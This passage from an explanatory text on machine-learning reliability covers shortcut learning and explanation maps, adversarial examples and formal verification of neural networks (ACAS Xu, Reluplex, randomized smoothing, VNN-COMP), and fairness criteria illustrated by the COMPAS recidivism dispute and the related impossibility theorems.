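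Maps can also mislead a developer trying to fix a shortcut. Zech and colleagues' maps, which were scaled to show only the strongest regions, highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's side. Removing the token probably would not have eliminated the shortcut. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

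Explanations sometimes help people find faults. In the experiment with wolves and snow, almost everyone identified the problem after seeing which parts of the pictures the classifier had used. DeGrave and colleagues call explanation methods a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. They used their maps to decide where to look, but the stronger evidence came from editing the images and measuring how the model's output changed, which requires no access to the inside of a model.

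The philosopher Juan M. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that trust doesn't depend on seeing inside at all. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán's version asks whether an algorithm tends to produce scientifically sound results, and looks for the answer in three kinds of external evidence:

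- Technical robustness, which includes validation against real data and a record of past success with similar methods.
- Scientific practice, meaning the skill of the experts involved and the fit between the model and established knowledge.
- Debate in the scientific community about what evidence is sufficient and which errors are tolerable.

Durán's main example is a 2016 network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", with a reported AUC of 0.954. The network's creators could have shown exactly which facial features it used, but Durán argues that this would only have described how it reached its answers. He considers it circular to justify those answers by the network's own workings. He rejects the model because it has no connection to any accepted account of crime, which is a social and legal category, and this objection would apply no matter how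 transparent the network was.

Durán is right that an explanation can't make a prediction trustworthy by itself, but it can give someone a reason to stop trusting one, as when it shows that a skin cancer model is detecting ink. He concedes in a footnote that a tool that described a network's features in terms experts understand could help them judge whether the network was scientifically sound. He also doesn't say how to weigh his indicators when they conflict, so a hospital couldn't use his theory to decide whether to trust a model that had good validation results but made its doctors uneasy.

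The asthma case is awkward for Durán's position. He treats it as a case of a statistically accurate model that doctors considered unreliable because they expected it to assume the same care for every patient. He describes the model as a neural network, but in Caruana and colleagues' account, the asthma rule came from the readable program, and the researchers only inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. The doctors' objection is the sort of outside evidence Durán has in mind, but they could raise it only because someone had been able to read the rule.

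## Worst-case inputs and mathematical proof of behaviour

A held-out test measures average-case reliability, meaning how often a model fails on cases drawn from some population. A fault that affects one case in a million barely changes that average, and a test with 2,000 cases would almost certainly miss it. Worst-case reliability requires that no input in a stated set produce a wrong output. It matters when one failure would be a disaster, or when people search for failures on purpose, such as users trying to get banned pictures past a filter. Stress tests can't establish worst-case reliability because they cover only the inputs a tester thought to try.

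### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model's output changes, although the right answer hasn't. A model f is robust at an input x within radius ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. Researchers mostly measure it either as the largest change to any single input value or as the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

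In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation algorithm to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The search succeeded on every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", though the alterations were hard to see.

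Random changes to an input do far less damage than changes chosen to cause errors. One network misread 1.54% of handwritten digits in testing. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, chosen changes of about 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small, deliberately chosen input changes can fool networks mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a score adds up 784 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.06 and lowering every other pixel by 0.06 increases the score by about 47. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 1.7.

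Adversarial examples built for one model can also fool another, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the target model. Those that Szegedy and colleagues built for a digit-recognition network fooled a smaller network 20% of the time.

Many researchers then proposed defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that stronger attacks had defeated most of them. The most successful defence was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Even with this defence, a model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Ruling out every attack requires a proof, which needs an exact statement of what the model must do.

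### A task whose rules fit in a formula

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

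Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Since every input is a physical quantity, an engineer can describe a dangerous situation as a set of ranges. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten required properties in this form. Two are below, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

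| | In words | If the inputs satisfy | Then the output must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2 | When the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. | distance ≥ 55,947.691; own speed ≥ 1,145; intruder's speed ≤ 60 | The score for "clear of conflict" is not the highest. |
| Property 3 | When the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". | 1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06; heading ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980; intruder's speed ≥ 960 | The score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. |

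Earlier certification work relied partly on 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a fault affected one encounter in ten million, a random test of that size would have an 86% chance of missing it.

### Two cases for every unit

Reluplex, a solver built by Katz and colleagues, checks a property by searching for an input that meets the property's input condition but breaks its output condition. If the search rules out every such input, the property holds.

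Each hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, can determine whether a violation exists. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one at a time.

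A tiny network shows how a solver can avoid most of them. It has one input x and two hidden units, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The solver has to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

1. Assume that the first unit is active, so x ≥ 0. The second unit must then be inactive, and the output is x, which is at most 1.
2. Assume that the first unit is inactive, so x ≤ 0. The second unit then passes on −x, which is also at most 1.

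Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range. Two units have four possible combinations of states, but one split was enough to prove the property.

Reluplex delays splitting by letting a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, then repairing the mismatch. It splits only on units that have needed five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the states of all the others. Reluplex needed 52,080 splits to prove property 3 on 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network.

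Katz and colleagues tried 171 combinations of a property and a network. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130 of them, showed that it failed in 36 and ran out of time on five. One of the proofs took 50 hours. Checking such properties is an NP-complete problem, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Property 3 held on every network tested. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36, but these failures turned out to be acceptable because the property as written was stricter than what the engineers wanted. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 was the only other property to fail, and its failure exposed a real error, because the network departed from the lookup table on at least one input. Simulations had already hinted at this discrepancy,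 and the plan was to retrain the network.

The same solver can determine whether the robustness condition holds for a given input. For one of five test points, it found an adversarial example within a radius of 0.05 and proved that none existed within 0.025.

### A statistical certificate

Exact solvers of that period couldn't handle networks large enough for ImageNet photographs, so Cohen and colleagues certified a different classifier built on top of the network. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer.

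Suppose the network gives that answer on noisy copies with a probability of at least p, which is more than one half. The smoothed classifier's answer then can't change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the distribution below it. The reason is that moving the image by a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for the least favourable network possible, this reduces the probability of the original answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). That is still more than one half as long as d is less than R.

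For example, if σ = 0.5 and the network labels 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph "cat", then the true probability of that label is at least 0.99, with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker could change 1,000 of the image's colour values by 9 steps each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, without changing the answer. If the attacker instead changed all 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet picture equally, the same radius would allow less than one step each.

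The certificate is statistical because p is estimated from a sample. In the experiments, Cohen and colleagues accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. Their underlying network, ResNet-50, is about 76% accurate on ImageNet without smoothing.

| Radius | Images classified correctly and certified to that radius | Ordinary accuracy of the same smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
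| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Certification was also slow, at 110 seconds per image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes both later versions that certify regions of other shapes and a series of negative results about the method.

### How large a network solvers can handle

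Exact verification has improved greatly since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three solvers each decided all 186 ACAS Xu cases in the contest, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. These included the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate a range of possible values for each unit, and splits the problem into smaller ones when those ranges are too wide to decide a case.

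The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all of the network's 18 properties, each covering small pixel changes to a single photograph.

However, a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the winning solver proved only 123 of 200 properties, although the test's organisers had removed the easiest cases. Another solver, ACT, reported proving all 200. That result is doubtful because the test contains few cases that would expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

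Some properties fail because the network is fragile. Three models that recognise German traffic signs with 82% to 96% accuracy accounted for 45 cases. The winning solver found adversarial examples in 36 of them, and no solver proved robustness in any.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network classified 84% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66% of the images, its classification was correct and provably would not change if every colour value shifted by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand shifts of up to 8 steps classified 57% of the images correctly, and 35% were both correct and provably stable under those shifts.

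### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof covers only the stated property. Property 3 applies to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, so it guarantees nothing at 1,900 feet. None of the ten properties rules out a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move after the advice. Katz and colleagues left a proof of collision avoidance to future work.

A proof may also not hold for the running software. Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round them, and Ladner and colleagues warn that a case very close to a boundary can give different results on different systems. Solvers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want solvers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

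Most perceptual tasks are hard to verify because nobody can state formally what correct behaviour is. For example, nobody can write a condition on pixel values that is true exactly when a photograph shows a pedestrian, which is why developers specify such tasks with labelled examples. The usual substitute is to prove that small changes to images with known labels don't change the model's output. This proof of robustness doesn't cover images that aren't close to a labelled one, and a robust model can still be useless. A model that gives every X-ray the same diagnosis is robust however large the changes are. A pneumonia model that relies on a hospital's markers might also be robust, since a small change to each pixel may not hide a marker.

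Some researchers have tried to state richer properties. For two text classifiers in the competition, they generated many rewordings of each sentence, converted these to lists of numbers, and required the classifier to give the same label to every point in the smallest box containing them all. The winner proved 418 of these properties and disproved 662 across both classifiers. But the box only approximates the set of sentences with the same meaning, because it can include points that match no sentence and leave out rewordings that nobody generated.

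Proof is more promising for models whose inputs are measured quantities, because experts can often state at least part of what they want from the model. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. The properties to be checked include monotonicity, meaning that the prediction must move in a consistent direction as certain readings change. Several solvers decided all 62 cases, proving 45 and refuting 17. A lender could similarly require that an extra missed payment never lowers an applicant's predicted risk. A model that gives every applicant the same risk would meet this requirement, so the lender would still need to check the accuracy of the predictions on held-out data.

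## Fairness criteria and the COMPAS dispute

The loan model described earlier flags 280 applicants who would have repaid. To see how its errors might affect different groups, suppose the 2,000 applicants belong to two groups of 1,000 and the lender rejects everyone the model flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, would repay | 200 | 80 |
| Not flagged, would default | 200 | 80 |
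| Not flagged, would repay | 300 | 720 |

The model flags 300 of the 500 defaulters in group A and 120 of the 200 in group B, so the true positive rate is 60% in both groups. The positive predictive value is also 60% in both. But the false positive rate is 40% in group A (200 of 500 repayers) and 10% in group B (80 of 800). The lender approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B.

Whether the model is fair depends on which of these numbers should match. A fairness criterion is a mathematical condition on how a model's scores or errors may differ between people or groups. In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, Y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and D is 1 if the model flags the applicant and 0 if the lender approves the loan.

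### Ignoring the protected attribute

The simplest criterion is that the model must not use the protected attribute, such as race, sex or religion. Two applicants whose records are otherwise the same then get the same output:

f(x, G = A) = f(x, G = B) for every record x

Withholding a protected attribute from a model prevents a lender from openly holding one group to a higher standard. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this approach ineffective because other inputs often reveal the attribute. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of zip codes, which can be highly correlated with ethnicity. A model without access to applicants' ethnicity can still give lower scores to everyone from a neighbourhood where one ethnic group lives.

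A lender that leaves the attribute out of its model still needs it in its records, because it can't fill in the table above without knowing who belongs to which group.

### Comparing approvals and errors

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 0 | G = A) = P(D = 0 | G = B)

Demographic parity is meant to prevent a model from shutting a group out of loans, jobs or other benefits. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, is a looser version. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The loan model approves 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, so it fails. To pass with group B's rate unchanged, the lender would have to approve 640 people in group A instead of 500.

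Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, which can happen unintentionally if there is little training data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups' base rates differ. In the loan example, a perfect model would flag the 500 defaulters in group A and the 200 in group B, so it would approve 50% of group A and 80% of group B. The second objection is less persuasive to someone who thinks the difference in default rates is a result of past discrimination.

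Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only the people who deserve the good outcome. For loans, these are the applicants who would repay:

P(D = 0 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 0, G = B)

Under this criterion, the harm is that creditworthy people lose loans because the model is worse at recognising them in one group than in another. The loan model fails it too, since the lender approves 60% of repayers in group A and 90% in group B. The model's equal true positive rates don't satisfy the criterion, because they cover only defaulters.

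Equalised odds requires the same of both repayers and defaulters:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The loan model meets this condition for defaulters but not for repayers. Equalised odds is meant to penalise models that work well only for the majority. A perfect model always satisfies it, so Hardt and colleagues argue that it gives lenders a reason to collect better data about everyone. But a model that rejects every applicant also satisfies it.

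A lender can achieve equalised odds without retraining the model by setting a different threshold for each group, sometimes with some decisions made at random. But the lender then treats applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which the rule against using the attribute was supposed to prevent.

### Comparing what a flag or a score means

Predictive parity requires that a flag be equally reliable in every group:

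P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Without it, a flag would be weaker evidence against members of one group, but the lender would still reject them. The loan model meets this criterion because the figure is 60% in both groups.

Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every value of the score, R, and not just to the flag:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r, for every score r and every group g

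Calibration within groups is meant to prevent scores from overstating the risk of one group and understating that of another. Model C, from the earlier discussion of calibration, is calibrated for the 2,000 applicants as a whole, with a default probability of 0.60 for flagged applicants and 0.215 for everyone else. But among the applicants it didn't flag, 40% of group A and 10% of group B would default. If the lender set interest rates by this score, unflagged applicants in group B would pay too much.

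Calibration within groups can't establish fairness by itself. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend, a score of 0.5 for everyone in A and 0.2 for everyone in B would be perfectly calibrated within both groups, even though the scores would depend only on group membership.

### Comparing individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, constructed examples in which a model satisfies demographic parity but treats individuals in a blatantly unfair way. A company might, for instance, deal with the wrong members of a minority, possibly to prove a point. Their alternative, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar treatment:

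D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes for person x, and D is the distance between two sets of probabilities. If the only outcomes are approval and rejection, D can be the difference between two people's chances of approval. Two applicants who are 0.1 apart can then have chances that differ by at most 10 percentage points, so if one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's must be between 60% and 80%. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have chances of 0% and 100%. The model therefore has to make some decisions partly at random.

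Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar people are, and Dwork and colleagues admit that obtaining it is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. The choice of measure also affects how groups fare, because individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the measure puts the two groups close together overall.

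Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the person they would have been in another group. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) explains that it relies on a causal model, which consists of background variables, observable variables and functions that connect them. A tester uses an applicant's record to estimate the background variables, changes the group, and works out what the rest of the record would then have been. If X_A and X_B are the applicant's records as a member of each group, the criterion is

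P(f(X_A) = s | X = x, G = g) = P(f(X_B) = s | X = x, G = g), for every output s

This would catch a model that penalises people for their ethnicity through their zip code, if the causal model includes an effect of ethnicity on where people live. The result is reliable only if that causal model is right, and data on outcomes often can't settle which causal model is right. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that call for different ideas of fairness but produce identical statistics for group, outcome and score.

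Checking demographic parity, equalised odds or predictive parity requires only data on predictions, actual outcomes and group membership. An outsider with this data can therefore check them without seeing the model, which helps when its formula is a trade secret.

### The earlier debate about fair tests

Versions of most of these criteria appeared decades before researchers began to study fairness in machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace them to the United States after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when people began to ask whether standardised tests for college places and jobs were discriminatory. A test resembles a simple model because the answers to its questions are added up to get a score, which colleges or employers use to predict later performance.

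In 1968, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service published a formal definition of test bias. It uses a single line to predict college grades from test scores for all students. The test is biased against a group if the line consistently predicts lower grades than the group's members go on to earn. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

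Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same for every group. The loan model meets this criterion because the lender approves 500 people in group A, where 500 would repay, and 800 in group B, where 800 would repay.

Model C's average predicted default rate is about 41% for group A, where 50% would default, and 29% for group B, where 20% would. The model is therefore biased against group B by Cleary's definition, but against group A if bias is judged by false positive rates.

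Also in 1971, Richard Darlington restated the competing ideas as correlations. Suppose group and later performance have a correlation of 0.2, and test score and later performance have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows how strongly the score may then correlate with group under each idea.

| Definition of a fair test | Permitted correlation between group and score | Closest modern criterion |
|---|---|---|
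| Cleary's | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | Calibration within groups |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | None |
| Group makes no difference to the score among people who perform equally well | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Equalised odds |
| Group and score are unrelated | 0 | Demographic parity |

The modern equivalents are exact only under certain assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Oddly, Cleary's definition allows a less accurate test to correlate more strongly with group and still count as fair. Darlington also proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions conflict except in special cases. He described Thorndike's as a compromise between the first and third definitions, and warned that a compromise might satisfy nobody.

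In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed the fairness criterion now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without recommending it. A journal devoted an issue to test fairness in March 1976. Linn argued that year that each formula contained value judgements that people needed to discuss openly. The research then largely stopped, and Cole wrote in 2001 that it had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

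Some of the ideas reached employers through the US employment service, which from 1981 ranked test-takers against others of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. Congress banned the practice in 1991, which makes it hard for US employers to use the kind of separate thresholds Hardt and colleagues describe.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

The argument started again in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

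ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest is not the same thing as a crime. They treated medium and high scores as a flag. The error rates come from 7,214 defendants, including these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
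|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. COMPAS therefore fails equalised odds by a wide margin.

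Northpointe replied that its scores were unbiased because they were about equally predictive for both races. It attributed the unequal error rates to the two groups' different score distributions, and said the rates were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. ProPublica accepted that one would expect more black defendants to be rated higher risk, because as a group they were more likely to be arrested again. But it called this "not the whole story", because the figures look different to a defendant. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a score might be unbiased from the judge's point of view but biased from the defendant's.

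Both sides used the same counts with different denominators. A judge knows a defendant's score but not their future, so needs to know what share of flagged people reoffend. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about how often people who don't reoffend get flagged. ProPublica itself confused the two in its answer to Northpointe, where it described the 45% as a share of the black defendants rated higher risk. Only 37% of those defendants did not reoffend, compared with 41% of the white defendants rated higher risk.

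Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), reanalysed the data using the standard from educational testing that goes back to Cleary. They asked whether a given score corresponded to the same rate of rearrest for both races. It roughly did:

| COMPAS category | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
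| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The AUC was 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. When Flores and colleagues controlled for the score, age and sex, a defendant's race made no significant difference to the prediction. This is good evidence that the scores meant much the same thing for both races, but it doesn't rebut ProPublica's finding about false positives.

Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for combining medium and high scores. When they flagged only defendants with high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This narrowed the gap in percentage points but raised the ratio to nearly three to one. Their stronger objection was that Northpointe had developed these scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. Since Broward County was using them before trial, this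 objection applies as much to the county as to ProPublica.

### Problems with the data and the formula

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious error in how ProPublica had built its two-year datasets. ProPublica removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45% and made the scores' positive predictive value look too high. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which were the main evidence for ProPublica's complaint, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

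Another of ProPublica's findings is weaker. Its reporters calculated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for criminal record, later reoffending, age and sex. Flores and colleagues objected to using later reoffending to explain an earlier score. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which tries to reconstruct parts of the secret formula, argues that COMPAS depends on age in a more complicated way than people had assumed. Once the researchers allowed for this, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

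The same paper suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. None of the group criteria would reveal this if the mistakes affected both races equally, but a wrong score could still keep someone in jail.

Later accounts sometimes claim more than ProPublica showed. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) says that more white reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole because of the errors. ProPublica's error rates compare pretrial scores with later arrests and don't measure what judges or parole boards did.

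### Lay people and a two-input formula

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, questioned whether COMPAS was worth using at all, which the dispute over bias had taken for granted. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and previous offences. The participants' predictions of who would reoffend were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula with two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS, which Dressel and Farid said used 137 inputs.

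The company, equivant, disputed the number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which says that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and play no part in the risk score. If so, the comparison is less unfavorable to COMPAS, but a formula with two inputs still performed as well.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), argued that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only facts relevant to risk, whereas a judge also hears much that is irrelevant or misleading. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, but judges rarely find out what happened to the people they released. Participants also earned a $5 bonus if more than 65% of their answers were correct.

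Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. Under conditions like those of the original experiment, they got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. They then asked participants to predict arrests for violent crime. Only 11% of the defendants in that sample were later arrested for one. COMPAS was 89% accurate, while participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate. COMPAS, however, was no more accurate than a rule predicting that nobody would be arrested.

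Lin and colleagues ran a more informative ranking test on a dataset from another state, where 9% of people returned to prison. Participants received fuller descriptions and no feedback. The half of the group they considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by LSI-R, a commercial tool, and 80% when ranked by a logistic regression that the researchers fitted. According to Scientific American, researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. But the two studies' results for simple models are consistent. Lin and colleagues' own regression was also more accurate than COMPAS on the original Broward County task, at 68% to 65%.

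## Why fairness criteria conflict, and what follows

No version of COMPAS could have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria unless it predicted every arrest correctly. A model's error rates and positive predictive value are mathematically linked to the base rate, so when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model's positive predictive value or at least one of its error rates must differ too.

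### One identity from the error table

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the equation that connects these quantities. The equation follows from the four cells of the error table. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The group contains pN real positives, and the model flags TPR × pN of them.
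2. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of real negatives, (1 − p)N.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In both loan groups, the true positive rate and the positive predictive value are 60%. For group A, with a base rate of 50%, the equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40%. For group B, with a base rate of 20%, it gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%. Both rates match the counts. If the lender cut group A's false positive rate to 10% and still caught 300 defaulters, it would wrongly flag only 50 repayers. Group A's positive predictive value would rise to 86%, making a flag much stronger evidence of default in group A than in group B.

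In the same equation, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the COMPAS gap. The base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which makes the factor p/(1 − p) about 1.6 times as large for black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged black defendants 1.9 times as often as white defendants. The rest of the gap arises because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72% against 52%). Its slightly higher positive predictive value for black defendants only partly offset this.

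### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of real positives is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of real negatives. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

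The proof can be short. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let s₁ be the average score of real positives and s₀ that of real negatives, the same in both groups. Then

p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, which rearranges to s₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s₁)

For loan group A, this means s₀ = 1 − s₁, and for group B it means s₀ = (1 − s₁)/4. Both equations can hold only if s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, so every defaulter must score 1 and every repayer 0. If the groups had equal base rates, the two equations would be the same and many scores would satisfy them, the simplest being to give everyone the base rate as their score.

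The argument doesn't depend on how the score is computed, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software. Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag equal shares of each group, also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the model can flag equal shares only if its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, in which case a flag gives no information about the outcome.

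Some philosophers have looked for a weaker condition to replace calibration. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved that equalised odds still conflicts with requiring only that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates do. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) found that another relaxation, which they call Spanning, is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

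### From the theorem to "no model can be fair"

Kleinberg and colleagues drew a modest conclusion, that almost any risk score is open to reasonable criticism as biased. Other scholars went further and wrote that unbiased programs don't exist. That conclusion needs several premises besides the theorem:

1. Base rates differ between groups, and the people who build a model have to take them as given.
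2. No useful model predicts perfectly.
3. A fair model must be calibrated within groups and must also have equal error rates.
4. It must meet these criteria exactly.

Nobody seriously disputes the premise about perfect prediction for loans or arrests. The other three are all open to challenge.

### Must the criteria hold exactly?

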